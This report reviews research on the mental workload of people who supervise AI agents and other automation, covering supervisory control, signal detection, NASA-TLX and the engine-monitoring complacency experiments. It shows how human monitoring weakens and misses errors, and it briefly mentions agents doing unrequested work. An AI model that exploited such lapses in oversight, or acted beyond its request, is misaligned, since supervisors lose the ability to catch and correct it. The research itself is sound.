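# The mental cost of supervising AI agents that surprise us: measurements, experiments and workable oversight ratios

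## What a supervisor of agents does, and what counts as a surprise

Supervisory control is work in which a person sets goals for a machine, lets it carry out the task, and steps in now and then. Pilots supervise autopilots this way, and control-room staff supervise chemical plants. A growing number of office workers now supervise AI agents, which are programs that plan a task, use tools such as a web browser or a command line, and act with little help. In this report, the person is the supervisor and the automated system is the agent, whether it is a drone, a car or a piece of software. Although the agent does most of the work, decades of research on control rooms and cockpits suggest that supervising it is often hard in a different way from doing the work oneself, because it takes attention, and when that runs out, the agent's errors get through.

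The name "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing staff. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a US National Research Council workshop, describe a cycle of five steps. The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the result to plan better next time. Their simplest case is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button. They add that in anything more complex, the supervisor cannot be aware of everything happening at once. The supervisor therefore has to choose where to look.

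### Four forms of supervision

The job of monitoring and intervening can take quite different forms. One is continuous watching, in which the supervisor follows the agent as it works and may step in at any moment, like a person behind the wheel of a self-driving car.

A supervisor whose job is to answer an agent's requests is free until one arrives. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar in Germany, sketches such a job for self-driving cars. One remote supervisor is responsible for a whole fleet but does not monitor it continuously. The cars refer critical situations to the supervisor and make split-second decisions themselves. Every request interrupts whatever the supervisor was doing, and the supervisor must first work out which car is asking, where it is and why. The supervisor also receives no request when an agent fails to detect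 its own mistake. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) nonetheless puts rules for when an agent must stop and ask at the centre of oversight, on the ground that nobody can review every decision of a fleet that never stops working.

When a supervisor approves single steps, the agent proposes each action and waits for a yes. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, works like this by default, but many users turn the approvals off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience use full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from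 approving every action to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible, though many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. In 17% of sampled interruptions the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The last form is reviewing finished work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers talked about review more than any other form. They rarely watched an agent in real time, and when they did, they mostly skimmed its log. The researchers suspect this was because the developers had split their work into tasks so small that there was little to watch. The habit may have changed since the interviews, which took place in the summer of 2025. In Anthropic's data, turns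 at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. To review an agent's work, the developers had to understand code they had not written, and after each correction they had to reread all of it because the agent might have changed something else.

### Bainbridge's irony

Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that the remaining tasks are an arbitrary collection. One of them is monitoring, which people do badly.

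Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, and somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Keeping a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The supervisor also cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen, because the computer makes them faster and takes more variables into account than a person can. The supervisor can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable, and if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whether that judgement can be trusted. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

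After noticing a fault, the supervisor must also take over, with skills weakened by lack of practice and little knowledge of the system's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone answering a sudden alarm has no time to do this.

This argument carries over only partly to AI agents. The "impossible task" step is weaker than it looks, because checking a result is sometimes much easier than producing it. A person who could not have written a program can still run it and see that it gives the wrong total. The half-hour limit concerns displays on which almost nothing happens, whereas a coding agent can produce more text in a day than anyone wants to read. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* separates the burden of too much checking from the dulling effect of too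 little to do, and notes that both can affect the same person on the same day. Bainbridge wrote mainly about the second, and recent authors still agree with her about it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls people poorly suited to long passive monitoring, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes monitoring as the supervisor's hardest function to perform well over time.

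Four terms from this research recur constantly, and people often blur them.

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited attention and thinking capacity that a task takes up. Researchers estimate it with questionnaires, second tasks done alongside the main one, and body signals. With AI agents, several demands can add to the load at once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that users must pursue their own goal while they grant permissions, judge accuracy and safety, and try to foresee consequences.

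Situation awareness is knowing what the agents are doing, what it means and what will happen next. Bainbridge's operators were building it when they came in early. A supervisor can have poor situation awareness even when workload is low, for example after having nothing to do for an hour and losing track of the agents.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare events as they spend more time on watch. It can affect even a supervisor who does not trust the agent at all.

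Complacency is checking automation less often than its real error rate warrants. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it depends on what the supervisor believes about the agent, and it can be present from the first minute. Rarely checking a very good agent is not complacent in itself. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that people pay less attention to systems as these become more reliable, and part of that may be a sensible use of attention. The harm comes when an anomaly occurs and the supervisor is, as the paper adds, less prepared to intervene.

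### Three things that pass for unpredictability

A surprise is a mismatch between what the supervisor expected the agent to do and what it did, whether or not the action was wrong. Sheridan and Hennessy describe two dimensions of trust in a system that help separate surprise from error: whether one can predict the consequences of an action, and whether those consequences are desirable. A supervisor who knows that an agent always gets dates in the American format wrong won't be surprised by those errors, but may be surprised when the agent correctly fixes a fault in a file the supervisor never mentioned.

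"Unpredictable agent" can therefore mean at least three things. First, the agent's error rate may vary, so that it handles nearly everything well in the morning and fails at a third of its tasks in the afternoon. Its supervisor expects errors but cannot tell when they will cluster. Second, the agent may act correctly but unexpectedly, as when an autopilot changes its mode for a good reason that the pilot has not worked out. The supervisor still has to spend time finding out that nothing is wrong. Third, a trusted agent may fail once after months of good work, when its supervisor has largely stopped looking. Bainbridge described how automatic control can make such a failure worse by compensating for a developing fault, which hides the fault until it is beyond control.

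These kinds require different things of the supervisor, so evidence about one may not apply to the others. An experiment in which people closely watch an erratic machine is weak evidence of how they would treat one that is odd but right. The kinds also mix in real use. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after half an hour or an hour an agent "starts doing random things" that the developer had not asked for. The agent may have been making more errors, or doing unrequested work that was partly fine.

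Surprisal, a measure from information theory, is one way to put a number on surprise. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the supervisor gave the action beforehand:

surprisal = −log₂(*p*)

An action that the supervisor gave a 1 in 2 chance of happening carries 1 bit of surprisal. A 1 in 4 chance carries 2 bits, and a 1 in 1,000 chance carries about 10. Suppose a supervisor correctly expects an erratic agent to fail in a quarter of cases and a trusted agent to fail once in a thousand. Over 1,000 actions, the erratic agent fails about 250 times at 2 bits each, for a total of about 500 bits. The trusted agent fails about once, which carries 10 bits. A supervisor could plausibly find the erratic agent tiring and the trusted agent dangerous.

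The probability in the formula is the supervisor's own expectation, which nobody can observe directly. An action the supervisor never imagined has no sensible probability, and setting the probability to zero makes the surprisal infinite. Surprisal also doesn't measure harm, so an oddly named file and a deleted database can have the same number of bits.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

We need a measure of how well people supervise to tell whether surprise makes them better or worse at it. The usual measure comes from signal detection theory, which treats a supervisor as someone deciding from imperfect evidence whether something is wrong. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

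Suppose an agent performs 1,000 actions, of which 10 are bad. Its supervisor catches 80% of the bad actions and wrongly stops 5% of the good ones. The 8 bad actions caught are hits, and the 2 that get through are misses. Of the 990 good actions, the supervisor stops about 50, which are false alarms, and allows about 940, which are correct rejections. Even this fairly good supervisor is therefore wrong in about 50 of 58 stops, or six out of seven.

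Two separate things produce such a result. Sensitivity is how well the supervisor can tell bad actions from good ones. The response threshold is how much evidence of trouble the supervisor wants before stopping the agent. In the standard model sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence from bad actions and from good ones, counted in standard deviations and written d′. For this supervisor it comes to about 2.5. Keep it fixed, move only the threshold, and the numbers shift like this:

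| Share of good actions wrongly stopped | Bad actions caught, of 10 | Bad actions missed | False alarms | Stops in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 6 | about 4 | 10 | 16 |
| 5% | 8 | 2 | 50 | 58 |
| 11% | 9 | 1 | 113 | 122 |

Going from the second row to the third catches one more bad action but adds more than sixty interruptions. Those interruptions are probably worthwhile if they prevent an agent from deleting a customer database, but they are not worthwhile if they only prevent a clumsy sentence in a draft.

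Accuracy alone does not show how well someone supervises. A supervisor who never stopped anything would be right about 990 actions in 1,000, or 99%, compared with 95% for the supervisor in the example. In Wixted's *Signal Detection Theory* (2026), two people score 84% and 74% correct on a memory test but have almost the same sensitivity. Their scores differ because the second says yes far more readily. A count of interruptions, such as Anthropic's, cannot show how well people supervise either, because it adds hits and false alarms together and leaves out misses.

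### Does unpredictability help or hurt?

Bainbridge wrote that supervisors will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, which suggests that a few more errors would keep them alert. But she thought it a mistake to raise the failure rate on purpose, because the supervisor would then stop trusting the system. She also cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because people still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

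Signal detection theory makes the disagreement more precise. An erratic agent may lead its supervisor to check more often and to stop it on weaker evidence, which raises both hits and false alarms. An agent that is often odd but right could have a worse effect if the supervisor treats oddness as a sign of trouble, because it would lower sensitivity, the supervisor's ability to tell good actions from bad ones. Any kind of surprise also takes time to resolve, which leaves a supervisor with several agents less time for the others.

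So unpredictability might sharpen supervision, overload it, or do both at once. Both can happen because a supervisor can catch a larger share of errors and still miss more of them. For example, a supervisor who catches 90% of an erratic agent's 100 errors misses 10, while one who catches 60% of a steady agent's 10 errors misses 4.

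## How mental workload is measured

The number of errors a supervisor misses shows how well supervision worked, but not how much mental effort it took. Two supervisors may both catch nine errors in ten, but if one has attention to spare and the other is at the limit, only the first could take on another agent. Researchers try to tell them apart by measuring mental workload.

Mental workload has no unit of measurement. *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload* (de Waard and Lewis-Evans, 2014) points out that one can state the force needed to lift an object, but how hard the lifting is depends on the lifter's fitness and training. Mental work has no measure equivalent to that force. Researchers therefore infer workload from what people report, how much attention they have left for something else, how their bodies react and how they behave.

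### Questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which came out of research on pilots in the 1980s. Hart and Staveland, who developed it, defined workload in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* as the cost to a person of achieving a particular level of performance. By this definition, the same job can impose different workloads on two people, so the person who did the job has to rate the workload.

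After a task, the supervisor marks six scales, each a line divided into 20 intervals, and each mark converts to a score from 0 to 100. The supervisor then sees all 15 possible pairs of scale names, such as "Effort" and "Mental Demand", and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the supervisor picks it, from 0 to 5.

Suppose someone has spent an hour approving a coding agent's steps and gives these answers:

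| Scale | What the supervisor rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | thinking, deciding, remembering, searching | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Temporal demand | time pressure | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Frustration | irritation, stress, discouragement | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Effort | how hard they had to work | 65 | 2 | 130 |
| Performance | how well they did, from good (0) to poor (100) | 40 | 1 | 40 |
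| Physical demand | pushing, pulling and other bodily activity | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 325 | 15 | 1,020 |

The weighted score is 1,020 / 15 = 68. The plain average of the six ratings is 325 / 6, or about 54. Most of the gap comes from physical demand, which has no weight in the weighted score but counts for a sixth of the plain average. People who supervise software from a desk will nearly always rate physical demand low, so plain averages make their work look lighter than a job that involves some lifting. The weights can also change the score a great deal. Another supervisor who gave the same ratings but ranked the scales in the opposite order would have a weighted score of about 40.

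Many researchers now skip the weights because weighting takes time and its benefit is unclear, according to *Synthetic TLX* (2026). Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that compared the weighted and unweighted versions. The unweighted average was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, "so it seems you can take your pick." *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) defends the full procedure as more informative without placing an unreasonable burden on participants. For supervision, the six separate ratings are probably more useful than either overall score, because frustration and time pressure need different remedies.

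The questionnaire can produce misleading scores. Five scales run from low to high, but the performance scale runs from good to poor, and NASA acknowledged in the manual that this had confused some people. A supervisor who did very well but marks 90 instead of 10 adds 13 points to the plain average. Memory is a bigger problem. Hart and Staveland noted that each moment's experience replaces the one before, so a rating covers only what the person remembers. A supervisor who has had fifty quiet minutes and ten frantic ones may rate the peak, the average or some mixture. Rating the task while watching a replay helps. NASA reported that such ratings correlated highly with those given during the task, including in a simulation of supervisory control.

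It is also hard to know what score is too high. Hart wrote that researchers were a long way from a "redline", a score above which workload is too high whatever the task. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025), a review and experiment from human-computer interaction research, cites a survey of 556 papers in which scores centred on 42, and two groups of people who only waited and still scored 12 and 15. A 68 is therefore high compared with other studies, but the number alone doesn't show that the supervisor should have fewer agents.

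Some researchers ask a single question several times during the task. One such method, Instantaneous Self-Assessment, shows how workload changes over time and relies much less on memory than a questionnaire given afterwards. However, each question interrupts the supervisor, so the method is poorly suited to studying how interruptions affect supervision.

### Secondary tasks

Researchers can measure how much attention a supervisor is using on the agents by giving the supervisor a second task. *The Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance* (Yeh and Wickens, 1984) describes this method. The second task takes up the attention left over from the main one, so the worse people do on it, the more attention the main task is taking.

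The standard version, the detection-response task, comes from research on driving. Every three to five seconds, a driver gets a light, a sound or a vibration and presses a button attached to a finger (Stojmenova and Sodnik, 2018, *Detection-Response Task*). Researchers record how fast the driver responds and how many signals he or she misses. Researchers at TU Darmstadt score only presses made between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the signal, because an earlier press is too fast to be a real reaction.

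In *The Tactile Detection Response Task*, Young, Hsieh and Seaman tested whether the method detects purely mental work. Participants pressed a button when they felt a vibration while doing an easy or a harder memory task by listening and speaking. The harder version slowed the button presses by about 90 milliseconds among 16 people in a laboratory and by about 135 milliseconds among 15 people on the road. It also raised the share of vibrations they missed, by 4% in the laboratory and 5% on the road. The harder version gave their hands and eyes nothing extra to do, so the delay must have come from the thinking.

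The method is harder to use with people supervising AI agents. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2016), the international standard for the task, covers things people do while driving, such as operating a media player. A signal every four seconds requires 900 button presses an hour, which is tolerable in a short test but impractical over a working day. When there is little to do, the buzzer could also keep a drowsy supervisor awake, hiding the problem being studied.

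A quick response to a secondary task may not mean that a person has capacity to spare for more work. Yeh and Wickens worked from a theory in which people have several partly separate mental resources, for example for seeing and hearing, or for words and positions in space. Someone reading a long change to a program might answer a buzzer promptly, because the buzzer needs hardly any of the resources that reading needs, yet have no capacity left to read a second agent's work. A better secondary task for this supervisor would involve reading, such as answering short written messages, though it would disturb the main task more.

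### Body signals

Mental effort has physical effects that researchers can record without asking people any questions. Pupils widen, and the time between heartbeats usually becomes more regular (lower heart-rate variability). An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical rhythms through electrodes on the scalp, and certain slow rhythms over the front of the head tend to strengthen when people hold more in mind. Cameras can track how long the eyes rest on each point and how often they move.

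Sensors provide a continuous record that shows the minute at which load rose. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite laboratory work in which a combination of sensor signals identified workload with better than 90% accuracy. But they would not use the sensors on the submarine crews they write about, because the equipment is fragile and intrusive, and somebody would have to recalibrate it at every change of watch.

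Each of these signals also responds to things other than mental effort. Pupils respond more strongly to light than to thought, so a supervisor who switches from a dark terminal window to a white web page will show a large change in pupil size unrelated to effort. Exercise and breathing alter the heartbeat.

Heart-rate variability can rise with mental workload, although the textbook pattern is a fall. It rose in one experiment when researchers increased the number of simulated drones each person controlled from two to six and shortened the time available. The researchers suspected that people were also working to control their emotions. A monitoring system built on the textbook pattern would have classified these overloaded people as relaxing.

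### Signals of surprise itself

Two body signals might directly reflect a mismatch between what a supervisor expected and what an agent did. This would be useful because nobody can observe the probability that the supervisor assigned to the agent's action.

One sign of surprise is a brief widening of the pupil. In *Pupil Dilation Signals Surprise* (2011), Preuschoff, 't Hart and Einhäuser recorded people's pupils during an auditory gambling game that separated how much a player expected to win from how uncertain the outcome was. The pupils widened when players turned out to have misjudged the uncertainty, which is close to what this report calls surprise, and did not simply follow either expected winnings or uncertainty. The response is slow, so in a busy control room the next event may arrive before the pupil has settled.

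The error-related potential is a change in the EEG within about half a second of seeing something go wrong. People produce it after their own mistakes and when a machine errs. In *Error-Related EEG Potentials Generated During Simulated Brain-Computer Interaction* (2008), Ferrez and Millán had five volunteers direct a simulated robot left or right through an interface that sometimes moved it the wrong way. Using the EEG recorded after each move, a classifier recognised 79.2% of the wrong moves and 83.5% of the correct ones.

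This classifier would make a poor alarm because errors are rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, 10 of them bad, it would flag about 8 of the bad actions and about 163 of the good ones. Only one flag in 21 would be right, compared with about one stop in seven for the human supervisor.

The larger limitation is that the brain cannot react to an error the person doesn't notice. A wrong figure that the supervisor believes will produce no error potential, while an odd but correct action may well produce one. Both signals are therefore less useful as safety devices than in experiments, where researchers can average over many events and learn which kinds of agent behaviour surprise people.

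### Behaviour and outcomes

Software that runs agents already logs much of what supervisors do, such as how long they look at a proposed action before approving it, how often they open the agent's record, and how quickly they answer a request. Collecting these logs costs almost nothing and doesn't interrupt supervisors. Researchers can use them to calculate utilisation, the share of time a supervisor is busy with agents. Drone researchers have suggested a utilisation ceiling of about 70%.

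Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson, in *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, tried to predict workload from such logs. In a NASA simulation, each pilot supervised 12 delivery drones and had to reroute some of them when part of the airspace closed. A statistical model used measures such as the number of new routes and the time to the first one to predict whether a pilot's NASA-TLX ratings would fall above or below the median. It was right 76% of the time for effort, 75% for mental demand, 66% for time pressure and 64% for frustration, compared with about 50% for guessing.

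The true figures are probably lower. The data came from ten pilots, and the researchers reported the best result from more than a thousand combinations of inputs and ways of splitting the data. Pandemic rules also kept the pilots from touching the controls, so they had to speak every command to a researcher. Still, the time to the first new route was a useful input for all four ratings. Chandarana and colleagues think this time partly reflects how long a pilot takes to turn to the problem and get oriented. A supervisor has to reorient in the same way when an AI agent does something unexpected.

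Conklin and colleagues propose estimating workload from the situation alone, but have not tested the idea. On a submarine, more than 15 tracked contacts or three manoeuvres in an hour would count as high load, whatever the crew member was doing. A similar estimate for software agents could use the number of agents running and requests waiting, but it would not capture any differences between supervisors.

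Time spent checking is easy to misread. A supervisor may take a long time to approve an action because they are reading carefully, are confused or have left their desk. They may approve it quickly because they did not look, or because they are expert enough to see at once that it is fine.

Planted errors avoid this ambiguity. The researcher puts known faults into an agent's work and counts how many the supervisor catches, which gives the miss rate directly. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Without planted errors, an organisation learns only about the misses that eventually cause visible trouble.

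Estimating a supervisor's detection rate precisely takes many planted errors. If a supervisor catches 16 of 20, the observed rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Planting enough errors to narrow that range makes them more common than they are in normal work, and people look harder when they keep finding errors, so the measured rate is too high. Planted errors also have to resemble real ones, and somebody has to remove those the supervisor missed before they do harm.

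A researcher can also test situation awareness by pausing the work and asking the supervisor what each agent is doing and what it will do next. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, cite Endsley's own review of 243 studies, in which objective tests of situation awareness had an average correlation of 0.46 with performance. That is a moderate relationship, but other researchers dispute it because they found a weaker one.

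### Why the measures disagree

One might hope that all these methods would give roughly the same answer. They often don't, and the disagreement has a pattern.

Yeh and Wickens studied dissociation, in which one version of a task produces better performance than another but feels harder. In their theory, performance falls when tasks compete for the same mental resource, such as vision, while how hard the work feels depends on the total effort a person puts in. The feeling depends especially on working memory, the small amount of information people hold in mind, because people can report only what passes through it.

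In an earlier experiment that Yeh and Wickens describe, people kept a moving cursor on target, sometimes while doing a memory task. Doing two easy tasks at once felt harder than doing one hard task, but people performed better. Three further experiments mostly supported the theory. Greater effort improved performance but also raised workload ratings, and the ratings were less sensitive than performance to competition between tasks. The theory also predicted that people would give more weight to perceiving and thinking than to responding when rating workload, but they weighted both about equally.

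*Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload* (Wickens and Yeh, 1988) lists keeping track of several tasks or display elements among the causes of disagreement between workload ratings and performance. A supervisor of several agents does both all day. A manager choosing between one difficult agent and two easy ones could therefore get one answer from a questionnaire and the opposite answer from the error count.

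The cursor experiment also included a display that predicted where the cursor would go. The display improved people's control, but they rated the task as harder than their performance suggested, because they had one more thing to watch. Showing supervisors an agent's plan in advance might have a similar effect, reducing surprises but giving them more to read.

Yeh and Wickens explain why ratings diverge from performance. In *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload*, Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015) found a wider disagreement among workload measures. They recorded brain rhythms, heartbeat, blood flow and oxygen in the brain, eye movements and questionnaire ratings from 150 people who operated a simulated ground robot. The measures were individually reliable, and several responded when the task changed. If all the measures reflected one underlying quantity, people who scored high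 on one would tend to score high on the others. But measures from different sensors were mostly independent of one another, and the link between NASA-TLX ratings and the body signals was barely stronger than chance.

In a study of 81 people in a simulated nuclear control room, the task that appeared hardest depended on how workload was measured. The questionnaire and brain oxygen levels indicated that watching gauges for changes was hardest. Heart rate and blood flow pointed to checking the settings of the controls, and some brain rhythms suggested that watching the gauges was the easiest task.

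Critics have judged NASA-TLX in particular harshly. Babaei and colleagues asked people to type with a single key while groups of letters lit up in turn. The groups changed every second for half the participants and every half-second for the rest. The fast version required about twice as many steps per letter, which the researchers took as proof that it was harder. Yet its users rated its workload at 48 on average, compared with 52 for the slow version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all 98 participants, the correlation between ratings and typing speed was only −0.23, so typing speed accounted for about 5% of the variation in ratings.

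This test was harder for the questionnaire to pass than it looks. One version had twice as many steps as the other, but each step was half as long, so both groups typed at almost the same speed (about 5.9 seconds per letter in the fast version and 5.6 in the slow one). Each participant also saw only one version. Hart and Staveland had warned that people have no fixed scale of workload in their heads, and comparing ratings from people who have each seen one condition requires such a scale. One result did favour the questionnaire, since doing a hard memory task beforehand did not affect the typing ratings.

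Another objection is that averaging relies on two assumptions nobody has shown to be true: that the step from 60 to 70 equals the step from 70 to 80, and that ten points of frustration equal ten points of time pressure. Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) examine the index's mathematics in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises, so equal steps on the scale do not mean equal steps in load. A fall from 80 to 60 therefore does not mean that a new interface removed a quarter of the workload.

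Defenders of the measures reply that we should expect them to diverge. Endsley and Sasangohar accuse the critics of ignoring research on how different measures capture different aspects of how people perceive and respond to workload. Hart made a similar point in 2006, arguing that designers need to know about workload as well as performance, because doing well on a hard task may take too much effort and dull monitoring with little to do can feel extremely demanding.

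This reply seems right as far as it goes, but if the measures capture different things, the supervisor's workload is not a single quantity, and a researcher who reports only one measure has to say which part of the workload it covers. Matthews and colleagues also advise particular caution when drawing conclusions about individuals. A signal that separates easy from hard conditions across 150 people may be a bad guide to whether one particular supervisor needs a break at a given moment.

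### Which measure for which question

The sensible choice depends on what someone wants to know.

| Question | Suitable measure | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two ways of supervising feels harder? | NASA-TLX, with the same people rating both | People forget the quiet stretches or rate their mood |
| Is there attention left for another agent? | A secondary task in a short test | A buzzer doesn't compete with reading |
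| When in the shift does load rise? | Repeated short ratings, or body signals compared with the same person's usual level | Questions interrupt; light and movement alter the signals |
| Which agent actions surprise people? | Pupil or EEG responses averaged over many events | Unnoticed errors leave no trace |
| Does the supervisor know what the agents are doing? | Questions during a pause | The pause breaks up the work |
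| Does the supervisor catch errors? | Planted errors, with false alarms counted too | Frequent planting keeps people unusually alert |

Only planted errors directly test whether oversight works, because low workload can mean either that supervision is easy or that nobody is doing it. A supervisor who approves every action without reading it would have a low questionnaire score, fast button presses and steady pupils, but would miss all of the agent's errors. A supervisor who reads everything would score worse on all three measures but catch most of the errors.

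Workload still matters, because a supervisor who catches nine errors in ten at full effort may not be able to keep that up all day. Collecting several measures at once is therefore worthwhile, as researchers did in 2026 with programmers reviewing code written by an agent. This is close to essential for unpredictable agents. If an erratic agent makes its supervisor work harder but also catch a larger share of errors, neither a workload questionnaire nor a catch rate would show both effects on its own.

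## The engine-monitoring experiments: steady automation is checked less than erratic automation

In the early 1990s, psychologists at the Catholic University of America in Washington tested whether people catch more of a machine's errors when its error rate keeps changing. People caught 82% of an automatic engine monitor's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when its reliability stayed constant (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*). Because the researchers planted every fault, they could also measure the miss rates directly, at 18% and 67%. The experiment is still the usual evidence that steady automation makes its supervisors complacent.

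### Three tasks at once

Participants did three tasks in separate windows of a PC flight simulation. In one window they used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre. In another they kept two fuel tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off. In the third they watched four engine gauges for a pointer that had moved away from its normal position.

Supervisors always did the first two tasks by hand, while an automatic monitor checked the gauges but missed some faults. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a US Navy report on what appears to be the same experiment, describes how this worked. When the monitor detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within 4 seconds. When the monitor missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the supervisor had 10 seconds to spot the pointer and press the right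 key. After that, the fault went away by itself and counted as a miss by the supervisor.

Each of the 24 participants completed 12 ten-minute blocks over four half-hour sessions, and each block contained 16 faults at unpredictable times. For half of the participants, the monitor handled the same number of faults in every block, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. But in the last two blocks, the researchers turned the monitor off for everyone to simulate a total breakdown.

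The numbers below cover the ten blocks in which the monitor was on. The last column is calculated as if the overall catch rates, 33% and 82%, applied to each version.

| Monitor's reliability | Failures left to the supervisor per block | Failures in ten blocks | Failures missed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 87.5% | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| Constant, 56.25% | 7 | 70 | 47 |
| Alternating | 2 or 7 | 45 | 8 |

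The average across the two constant versions is 45 failures, the same as in the alternating version, so having more failures to practise on does not explain why the alternating group did better.

In the first block, any difference between the groups could have been due to chance, but from the second block on the difference was clear. The alternating group passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group stayed low. When the monitor broke down completely, the constant group improved but did not reach the others' level.

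Parasuraman and colleagues could rule out several simple explanations for the difference. Both groups had been equally good at monitoring the gauges by hand during practice, and they responded equally fast. The alternating group also caught more failures without doing measurably worse at the joystick and fuel tasks.

The level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose monitor failed seven times in ten minutes caught about as small a share of the failures as people whose monitor failed twice. But only about six people used each constant version, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. May and colleagues (1993) did find that people caught more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than when they watched the gauges without automation.

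In a second experiment, monitoring the gauges was the only task. Participants detected nearly all the failures, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy to see when people watched the gauges, and participants in the first experiment presumably missed them because they were looking elsewhere.

### Where the attention went

The researchers' explanation is that supervisors shift their attention to the manual tasks once the automation seems predictable. If they neglect the joystick, the target immediately drifts off, whereas neglecting a gauge usually has no immediate consequence. The instructions also encouraged this shift. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated, but added that the monitor was not fully reliable and that participants had to catch what it missed. The alternating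 group heard the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain the difference between the groups.

The team had predicted the result from psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". People form a view of a thing when they first meet it, and the view hardens each time the thing behaves the same way. If a monitor's behaviour changes every ten minutes, the view has no time to harden.

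Psychologists often model this sort of learning with a delta rule, in which a person corrects an estimate by a fraction of the latest surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

Here the outcome is 1 if the monitor handles a fault and 0 if it fails, and α is the learning rate. If α is 0.1, someone who thinks the monitor is 87.5% reliable will raise that estimate to 88.75% after a success and lower it to 78.75% after a failure. People appear to raise α when conditions are volatile, although individuals differ a great deal. If so, a monitor whose reliability alternates would keep its supervisor quick to react, and a couple of failures would be enough to make the supervisor check the gauges again.

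The rule also suggests why the people with the 56.25% monitor didn't check more. In a typical block, they could see nine red lights but caught only two or three of the seven failures, so the monitor would have looked about 80% reliable to them. Because they checked too little, they missed failures that would have lowered their estimate and made them check more, and seven failures in ten minutes were apparently too few to change this.

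Such learning does not have to be deliberate. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a simulated network of simple units that learns from experience and has no equivalent of smugness or laziness. The model reproduces the basic complacency effect and the benefit of varying reliability. It also reproduces the effect of occasionally handing the task back to the person, which might keep people alert better than letting the automation fail. A model that fits known results is only modest evidence that people work the same way.

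### Tests of the result

Singh and colleagues (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, tested whether people monitored poorly because the gauges sat at the edge of the display, while the manual tasks had the centre. They moved the gauges to the centre and reran the experiment with 12 people who were not pilots, six with the constant 87.5% monitor and six with the alternating one. The constant group still monitored poorly and the alternating group did not. The sample was small, but if the gauges' position explained a gap of nearly 50 percentage points, moving them should still have had a noticeable effect.

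Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) used the same kind of simulation but let the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. People doing all three tasks were worse at noticing this single failure than at noticing faults under manual control. Fewer of them noticed it when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten, though this drop may partly reflect the general effect of time on watch. People who had only the gauges to watch did equally well early and late. The problem therefore does not depend on repeated failures, and competition from other work again seems to trigger it.

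The lack of such competition probably also explains why an earlier study found no complacency. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had people do nothing but watch a simulated air traffic display for two hours, with or without a computer aid that warned of possible collisions. The aid failed twice, and the people who used it caught the conflicts about as well as those without it. After 1993, this result looked less like evidence against complacency and more like the gauges-only experiment.

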